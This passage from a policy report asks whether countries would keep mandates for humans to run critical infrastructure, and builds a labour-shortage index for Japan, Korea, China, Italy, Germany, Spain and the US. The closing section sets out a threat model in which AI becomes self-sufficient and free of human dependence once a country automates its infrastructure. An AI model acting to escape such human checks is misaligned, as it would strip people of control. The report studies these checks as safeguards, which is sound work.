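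Some companies had not expected this. The Star's *Japan stops accepting new specified skilled workers in food service sector* (2026) reports that the operator of the Yudetaro chain of noodle restaurants had planned scholarships for 20 students from Myanmar, whom it hoped to employ later. Like the builders in the flood plain, it had guessed at future policy, and the government was stricter than it expected. Jiji Press' *Regional Eateries Hit Hard by Halt on New Foreign Worker Admissions* (2026) describes a survey of 113 restaurant companies, in which 44 per cent of those outside the main urban prefectures said the halt had greatly affected recruitment, compared with 28 per cent of those inside. Workers had probably moved to cities, where wages are higher.

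The shortage also spread to kitchens in hospitals, care homes and schools, which were classed as restaurants. On 19 October the government proposed reclassifying their work as food manufacturing from April 2027, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (2026). That category has a limit of 133,500 people and was 76 per cent full in July, which left about 32,000 places. The cabinet was due to decide in December. The overall limit on foreign workers in the two programmes would stay the same, and ordinary restaurants would remain closed to most new applicants.

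A state could weaken a human-operation mandate in the same way, without repealing the law. It could classify a control room as a data centre, or count a person who watches a screen as an operator. The number of protected posts could stay the same while the people in them did less and less of the work. The Japanese plan also began with hospitals, where a shortage hurts people voters care about. A government might similarly start by exempting hospital power supplies or ambulance dispatch.

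Immigration rules are an imperfect comparison, because Japan expected to revise its limits every five years and nobody had relied on the halt for safety. But the government proposed an exception only about six months after the halt began, even though the workers involved were a small part of the labour force.

### Current laws and pledges

None of the main AI laws or pledges in these countries requires people to operate critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) says the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, where relevant, build in limits that the systems cannot override.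 The overseers need suitable training, competence and authority.

Software that did all of a dispatcher's work might not count as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, and a grid run by software would need that software to function.

The oversight duties are not yet in force because an amendment from July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to uses that the Act lists separately, including critical infrastructure. For AI in products such as machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The EU never promised to keep human operators, but the delay shows that it can postpone even this weaker requirement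 before it costs anyone much.

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend different levels of human involvement for different tasks. Software would balance the load on a grid in milliseconds without anyone's approval. In stable conditions, it would run the system while people watched and could take over. People would have to approve important steps in restoring service, and in a crisis they would set the goals and limits. This may be a sensible way to use AI safely, but AI systems would do most of the routine work without human help, and dispatchers would lose much of the daily practice that prepares them for a crisis.

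South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to have people manage and supervise those systems. They include some used for energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. The act does not reserve any operating work for people, and its penalty for automating a power grid would be close to zero. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than an average Korean worker earns in a year, and a company that neglects supervision would generally face it only after ignoring an official order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

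China's pledge is broader but even less specific. In its account of the November 2026 talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen, China called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A person with a stop button or a government that set the goals of a fully automated grid might both satisfy this. The statement doesn't specify which infrastructure it covers, who would inspect it or what the penalty would be for breaking it, so another state would struggle to prove that China had done so. The two countries' 2024 statement was more specific, since it said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

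Some older safety rules go further than any of these. American regulations require a licensed operator at the controls of a nuclear power plant whenever it is running, and allow only licensed operators to handle those controls. The regulator wrote these rules to exclude unqualified people rather than software, but in effect they require human operators. They have lasted for decades because an operator costs little compared with the value of a reactor's output, inspectors visit regularly, and the regulator can shut a plant that breaks the rules. Even so, in 2024 the regulator proposed more flexible staffing for new types of reactor, whose developers say they need fewer people.

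## Combining the measures into a ranking

Labour statistics can suggest where a human-operation mandate would cost most if the four measures are rescaled, weighted and combined into a single score, called a composite index. They are little help in judging how much a state values the mandate or what would happen if it broke its promise. No statistical agency seems to publish such an index. The ranking below is an illustration based on public data for South Korea, Japan, Italy, Spain, China, Germany and the United States.

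### Published indexes that come close

The nearest published index is Mercer and Marsh & McLennan Insights' *The Aging and Automation Resilience Index*. It scores 20 countries on how well older workers are likely to fare, using data mostly from 2017. Korea and Italy share the lowest score, 7.1, followed by China with 7.4 and Japan with 8.9. Germany scores 16.7 and the United States 17.2, while Denmark has the highest score, 20.4. Spain is not in the index.

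A third of each score reflects how well a country can cope with ageing, a third how well its older workers can cope with automation, and a third how adequate its pensions are. Good pensions do not help a grid company find dispatchers, and may make it harder because experienced staff can afford to retire. A country also does worse on the index if machines could do much of its older workers' work. The share of their tasks that machines could do is 76 per cent in China and 52 per cent in the United States. Under a mandate to keep humans running critical infrastructure, a high share could be an advantage, since automating those jobs would free people for control rooms. On the ageing part alone, Korea does slightly better than Germany.

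Two other indexes are less closely related to this question. OECD's *Labour market pressure* describes an index of how much a country could gain from hiring people for their skills rather than their formal qualifications. Trader Summit's *Introducing “The Problem Index”*, from a website for traders, compares the number of dependants in a country with its net migration.

### From four measures to one score

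The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps, from defining what an index should measure to presenting the results. This ranking is meant to measure how much a shortage of workers would raise the cost of a mandate through 2040–2050.

The handbook warns against mixing inputs and outputs, such as counting both research spending and new products in an index of innovation. The four measures have this fault. Ageing and closure to foreign workers can cause a shortage, unfilled jobs are a sign of one, and robots are one possible response. Because ageing countries tend to buy more robots, the ranking may count some of the same pressure twice. Statistical methods can sometimes detect such overlaps, but the handbook advises against using them when there are few countries compared with the number of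 measures, as is the case here with seven countries and four measures.

Each measure has to be on the same scale before it can be combined with the others. The usual method gives the country with the least pressure 0 and the country with the most 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The subtraction is reversed for openness to immigration, where a low value means more pressure. The table shows the original figures with the scores in brackets.

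| Country | Old-age ratio, 2054 | Vacancy rate, 2025 | Foreign share of residents | Robot density, 2024 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 80.0 (0.89) | 2.6% (1.00) | 3% (0.85) | 446 (0.27) | 0.75 |
| South Korea | 84.5 (1.00) | 0.6% (0) | 4% (0.79) | 1,220 (1.00) | 0.70 |
| China | 64.2 (0.51) | Missing | 0.06% (1.00) | 166 (0) | 0.50 |
| Italy | 76.6 (0.81) | 1.7% (0.55) | 11.2% (0.41) | About 230 (0.06) | 0.46 |
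| Germany | 59.7 (0.40) | 2.4% (0.90) | 19.1% (0) | 449 (0.27) | 0.39 |
| Spain | 76.2 (0.80) | 0.9% (0.15) | 18.4% (0.04) | About 230 (0.06) | 0.26 |
| United States | 42.9 (0) | Left out | 15% (0.22) | 307 (0.13) | 0.12 |

Italy's score, for example, comes from these steps:

- Ageing: (76.6 − 42.9) ÷ (84.5 − 42.9) = 33.7 ÷ 41.6 = 0.81
- Vacancies: (1.7 − 0.6) ÷ (2.6 − 0.6) = 1.1 ÷ 2.0 = 0.55
- Closure: (19.1 − 11.2) ÷ (19.1 − 0.06) = 7.9 ÷ 19.04 = 0.41
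- Robots: (230 − 166) ÷ (1,220 − 166) = 64 ÷ 1,054 = 0.06
- Average: (0.81 + 0.55 + 0.41 + 0.06) ÷ 4 = 0.46

The ageing figures come from the OECD. Japan's vacancy rate is for June 2025 and comes from its Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The German, Italian and Spanish rates are for the third quarter of 2025 and come from Trading Economics' *Job Vacancy Rate*. Using rates for the first half of 2025 instead would not change the order. Euronews' *Over 1 million jobs are vacant in Germany* (2025) gives those as 2.5 per cent for Germany, 1.7 for Italy and 0.8 for Spain.

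Even equal weights imply an exchange rate between the measures. Because the vacancy rates span only two percentage points, one point of vacancies counts as much as 21 points of the old-age ratio, or 527 robots per 10,000 factory workers. If a recession cut Germany's vacancy rate from 2.4 to 1.4 per cent, its average would fall from 0.39 to 0.27, almost level with Spain's. A temporary downturn would have a large effect on a score meant to describe the 2040s. The OECD handbook calls weights value judgements, whichever method produces them.

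### Missing and doubtful figures

China has no published national vacancy rate, so its score is the average of the other three measures. This assumes that its vacancies are as bad as the rest of its record. A vacancy score of 0 would lower its average to 0.38 and move it from third to fifth place, while a score of 1 would raise its average to 0.63 and leave it third.

The United States publishes a vacancy rate with a definition close to Eurostat's. It was about 4.4 per cent in June 2025, far above the other countries' rates. Americans change jobs more often than Europeans or Japanese do, so part of the difference probably reflects turnover rather than a shortage of workers. The ranking therefore leaves the US rate out. This is a judgement, so one of the tests below includes it.

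The 0.6 per cent estimate for Korea is based on posts that employers failed to fill. A separate test uses the 2.5 per cent shortage that employers reported.

The robot densities of Italy and Spain must lie between China's 166 and Switzerland's 294. The table uses the midpoint, 230, which is close to IFR's EU average of 231. Moving either country to the top or bottom of the range would change its average by only about 0.015, which is not enough to change its rank.

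The share of foreigners in East Asian countries would be slightly higher under the European definition. Raising Japan's share from 3 to 4 per cent to allow for this would lower its average by just 0.01.

The OECD handbook warns that estimates can make users think the data are complete. Here, the missing values for China and the United States and the doubtful value for Korea are all in the vacancy column, so that column is the least reliable.

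### How the order changes

The next table shows each country's place when one or two choices change. First place means the most pressure.

| Version of the ranking | Japan | Korea | China | Italy | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rise in old-age ratio, not level | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Eurostat's ageing figures for Europe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
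| China's old robot density | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Robot density reversed | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Robot density left out | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Vacancies left out | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Robots and vacancies both left out | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Korea's shortage rate used for vacancies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| American vacancies included | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
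| Ranks instead of rescaled values | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Geometric mean, lowest score 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Geometric mean, lowest score 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| **Highest place** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Lowest place** | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Korea's place depends mostly on how robots are interpreted. It comes first or second in most versions if having many robots is counted as a sign of pressure to automate, but drops to sixth, behind Spain, if robots are counted as relieving a shortage by freeing people for other work. No other change moves a country so far. With robots left out altogether, Korea and Italy are practically tied, with averages of 0.598 and 0.592.

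Whether Japan or Korea ranks first also depends on whether the American vacancy rate is included. Including it stretches the scale, which lowers Japan's vacancy score from 1.00 to 0.53 and puts Korea ahead, even though nothing has changed in either country. The handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks in this way.

With the old count of factory workers, China's robot density in 2024 would have been about 550, and its average score would rise from 0.50 to 0.61, still below Korea's 0.70. The new count matters more in the version that reverses robot density, where China's lower density raises its score and it comes second with 0.84, behind Japan's 0.87.

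Using Eurostat's 2023 projections for ageing lowers the averages of Italy, Germany and Spain by 0.05 or 0.06 without changing the order. Eurostat's 2026 round also gives the ratio with a working age of 20 to 64, and includes versions with non-EU immigration a third higher or lower. These might separate Spain from Italy, which are nearly identical in the UN figures. According to Euronews (2026), the new round projects that Spain's population will grow by around 10 per cent by 2055, while Italy's will decline throughout.

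A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root instead of adding them up, so a high score on one measure makes up less for a low score on another. This would suit a mandate if a shortage became serious only when several pressures came together. But a single 0 would make the whole result 0, so the scores need a lower limit above 0. With a limit of 0.1, Korea ranks second and Italy third, but with a limit of 0.01, Italy overtakes Korea, whose low vacancy rate lowers its result.

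Using ranks limits the effect of extreme values. Korea's robot density counts only as the highest, even though it is almost three times the next highest. But ranks also treat the gap of three robots between Germany and Japan the same as any other difference of one place.

### Which positions hold

Japan comes first or second in every version of the ranking. In the original, it scores higher than Italy and Spain on all four measures, so no choice of weights could put either of them above it. That result depends on measuring the level of ageing rather than its speed, and on counting robots as a sign of pressure, because Italy and Spain have fewer robots than Japan and are set to age faster.

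The United States ranks last except when its own vacancy rate is included. Spain is always in the bottom three because it has many immigrants and few unfilled jobs, even though its old-age ratio is almost as high as Italy's. Italy ranks between second and fourth, and Germany between fourth and sixth.

China ranks between second and fifth in the table, but giving it the highest vacancy score and also counting robot density in reverse would put it first, narrowly ahead of Japan. The OECD handbook recommends testing many sources of uncertainty together, which would probably widen most of the ranges.

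Korea ranks anywhere from first to sixth, too wide a range to place it usefully. The data show that it is ageing fastest and is fairly closed to foreign workers, but not whether its robots make a mandate harder to keep.

### High pressure and weak promises

A high score means only that a shortage of workers could make the mandate expensive. The promise fails when the cost exceeds the benefit of keeping it plus the penalty for breaking it, and the index measures neither the benefit nor the penalty. Adding a fifth column for each state's record of keeping promises would blur the difference between cost and reliability. A state with severe shortages and strong courts could get the same average as one with plenty of workers and no intention of keeping its word, although they would need quite different help.

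It is better to set the scores and the countries' nuclear decisions side by side. Japan and Korea, which usually have the highest scores, each planned to end nuclear power and dropped the plan within five years. Germany, with a much lower score, completed its phase-out, and Italy, in the middle, kept its ban for decades. The supply of workers had little to do with these decisions, so they are weak evidence that costly rules fail where workers are scarce, even though the pattern seems to fit. Imported fuel, accidents, elections and the legal form of the promises probably explain more.

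Japan's labour rules offer more relevant but mixed evidence. Japan kept its overtime limit for truck drivers, but it soon proposed loosening its halt on foreign restaurant workers. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a country's promise more closely, but it does not mean that the country will break it.

### The five countries

**South Korea** faces the steepest ageing but has no general shortage of workers now. It could probably staff a mandate fairly easily in the early 2030s, especially if it trained some of its young job seekers. The pressure would come later and keep growing after 2050, so a promise made now would become much harder to keep. Korea's nuclear policy also shows how little a government plan can bind the next president. Of the five, Korea has the most to gain from putting the mandate into law and training operators early, before the number of young people falls further.

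**Japan** shows the most consistent signs of pressure. Its population is old, it has many unfilled jobs, and it is considering a limit on foreigners. However, the national vacancy rate overstates the difficulty of staffing a control room. If we used the 0.3 per cent rate for utilities on the same scale, Japan's vacancy score would fall to 0 and its average to 0.50, level with China's. A Japanese promise to keep people running the grid therefore looks more credible than one covering ports, railways and repair crews, where vacancies are more common.

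**China** cannot be placed reliably, because it has no comparable vacancy rate and its robot figures have changed so much. Its population will be only moderately old by 2054 standards but is ageing fast, and the country is too large for immigration to replace the workers it loses. The main reasons for outsiders to doubt that China would keep a mandate are political, and they apply whatever the state of its labour market. Voters could not remove a government that dropped the mandate, courts would be unlikely to stop the leadership, and foreign inspectors would struggle to check thousands of sites. However, a leadership that believed AI threatened its control might value the mandate very highly and could impose it on unwilling companies.

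**Italy** would face substantial costs, though probably lower ones than Japan, by a margin that depends on migration. Reuters' *Italy's working age population set to shrink by one fifth* (2025) reported a projection by Istat, the national statistics agency, of 29.7 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2050. A year later, Istat projected 30.4 million. The difference of 700,000 is almost three times the mandate in the earlier example, so one revision can matter more than the mandate. Italy's ban on nuclear power lasted a long time because voters backed it twice. A mandate with similar support might survive, but one passed quietly by parliament would have less protection.

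**Germany** looks the most able of the five to keep a mandate. Its old-age ratio rises the least, it has a large foreign-born population, and it carried out a costly nuclear phase-out after reversing course once. Its weakness is the supply of trained workers. More than half of its pressure in the index comes from vacancies, which a weak economy can reduce for a while without fixing the underlying shortage. A lack of staff for a few hard-to-fill posts, such as signallers in particular signal boxes, could still lead Germany to break the mandate unless it trained enough people for them.

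### Taiwan, Singapore and Poland

Poland's place in the ranking is approximate. The OECD expects Poland's old-age ratio to rise from 33.7 in 2024 to 67.8 in 2054, and its population aged 20 to 64 to fall by more than 35 per cent by 2064, as in Korea and Italy. But Poland had only 98,700 vacancies in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.80 per cent of posts, according to *The demand for labour in the Quarter 2 of 2026*, from the Polish statistics office, GUS. On the same scales as the other countries, Poland scores 0.60 for ageing and 0.10 for vacancies.

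Poland is not in the top ten for robot density, so its density is below 294 and it can score at most 0.12 on that measure. Its average must lie between about 0.17 and 0.46, however many foreigners live there. That puts it above the United States and no higher than Italy. Like Spain, Poland faces severe ageing but has few unfilled jobs now. Its old-age ratio should pass Italy's and Japan's by 2084, so the pressure could last longer.

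Singapore's high robot density of 818 is weak evidence about its infrastructure. As IFR points out, a small country with few factory workers can reach a high density with relatively few machines. Foreigners without permanent residence make up roughly three in ten of Singapore's residents, so it would score 0 for closure. Its government can adjust the number of foreign workers quickly, but it may not want them in its most sensitive control rooms. Singapore's port matters far beyond its borders, so a mandate there could affect a lot of trade while employing very few people.

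Taiwan has one of the world's lowest birth rates, a robot density of 302 and more than 800,000 migrant workers in a population of about 23 million. It resembles Korea in ageing and immigration, and the United States in robot density. Taiwan is clearly important to AI, but any place in the ranking would be a guess, because the OECD's table of old-age ratios does not include it and this report has no comparable figure for that ratio or for vacancies.

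### Whether the weakest promise matters most

The reason to look for the country least likely to keep its word holds only if AI systems could become self-sufficient in any one large country that let them. This is most plausible if that country could make its own chips, robots and power equipment. Otherwise, AI systems there would still depend on people elsewhere.

Spain has modern ports and a national grid, but no factories for the most advanced chips. If it stopped requiring human operators, its AI systems would still depend on Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, and on the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Korea supplies much of the memory, and Japan supplies many of the silicon wafers. If those countries kept human operators, AI could still depend partly on people even after other countries had automated.

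Suppose four countries supply AI, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of keeping its mandate for humans to run critical infrastructure. The chance that all four keep it is about 6 per cent, while the chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent. If any one country could support AI alone, the 6 per cent figure would matter, because one country dropping its mandate would be enough to end AI's dependence on humans. If AI needed supplies from all four, the 94 per cent figure would matter, because one country keeping its mandate might preserve that dependence.

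The higher figure is too optimistic. States watch one another, so if one drops its mandate, others become more likely to follow. Existing chips would also keep working for some years after a supplier stopped, which would give AI systems time to replace that supplier. A human-operation mandate for infrastructure also makes a chip factory depend on people only through the power, water and transport it uses, not for the work inside it. A factory with its own automated power station would avoid part of that dependence.

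The places that make essential equipment do not always have the worst worker shortages on the index. The Netherlands had the highest vacancy rate among EU countries with comparable data in early 2026, at 4.0 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail. But the OECD expects its old-age ratio to reach only 48.9 in 2054, well below Germany's. The Netherlands would therefore be near the top of a ranking based on vacancies but look like a minor concern in one based mainly on ageing.

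China deserves more attention than its middle ranking suggests, because it comes closer than most countries to having every part of the supply chain. It makes many of its own robots and plans to direct its AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR. It still lags in the most advanced chips, but if it closed that gap by the 2040s, it might be able to support self-sufficient AI without the cooperation of Taiwan or the Netherlands. Other countries' mandates would then protect much less. Japan, which IFR calls the world's predominant robot-making country, would matter more for the machines it supplies than for how many of its own ports automated.

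The United States is last in most versions of the ranking, yet it has the largest concentration of AI data centres and many of the leading AI companies. Ageing would put little pressure on an American mandate for human operators, but fast growth in AI could put much more on it, because the operators would become costly if they limited the power supply for new data centres. The labour measures don't include this cost.

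However, industries can move over 25 years. A country that dropped its mandate could attract data centres within a few years and, more slowly, chip and robot factories, so Spain might be unimportant to AI in 2026 but important in 2045. Governments could limit this by controlling exports of chipmaking machines to countries without a mandate, but they would have to start before the factories moved. Until the factories move, the promises that matter most are probably those of China, the United States and Taiwan, only one of which has a stable rank in the index.
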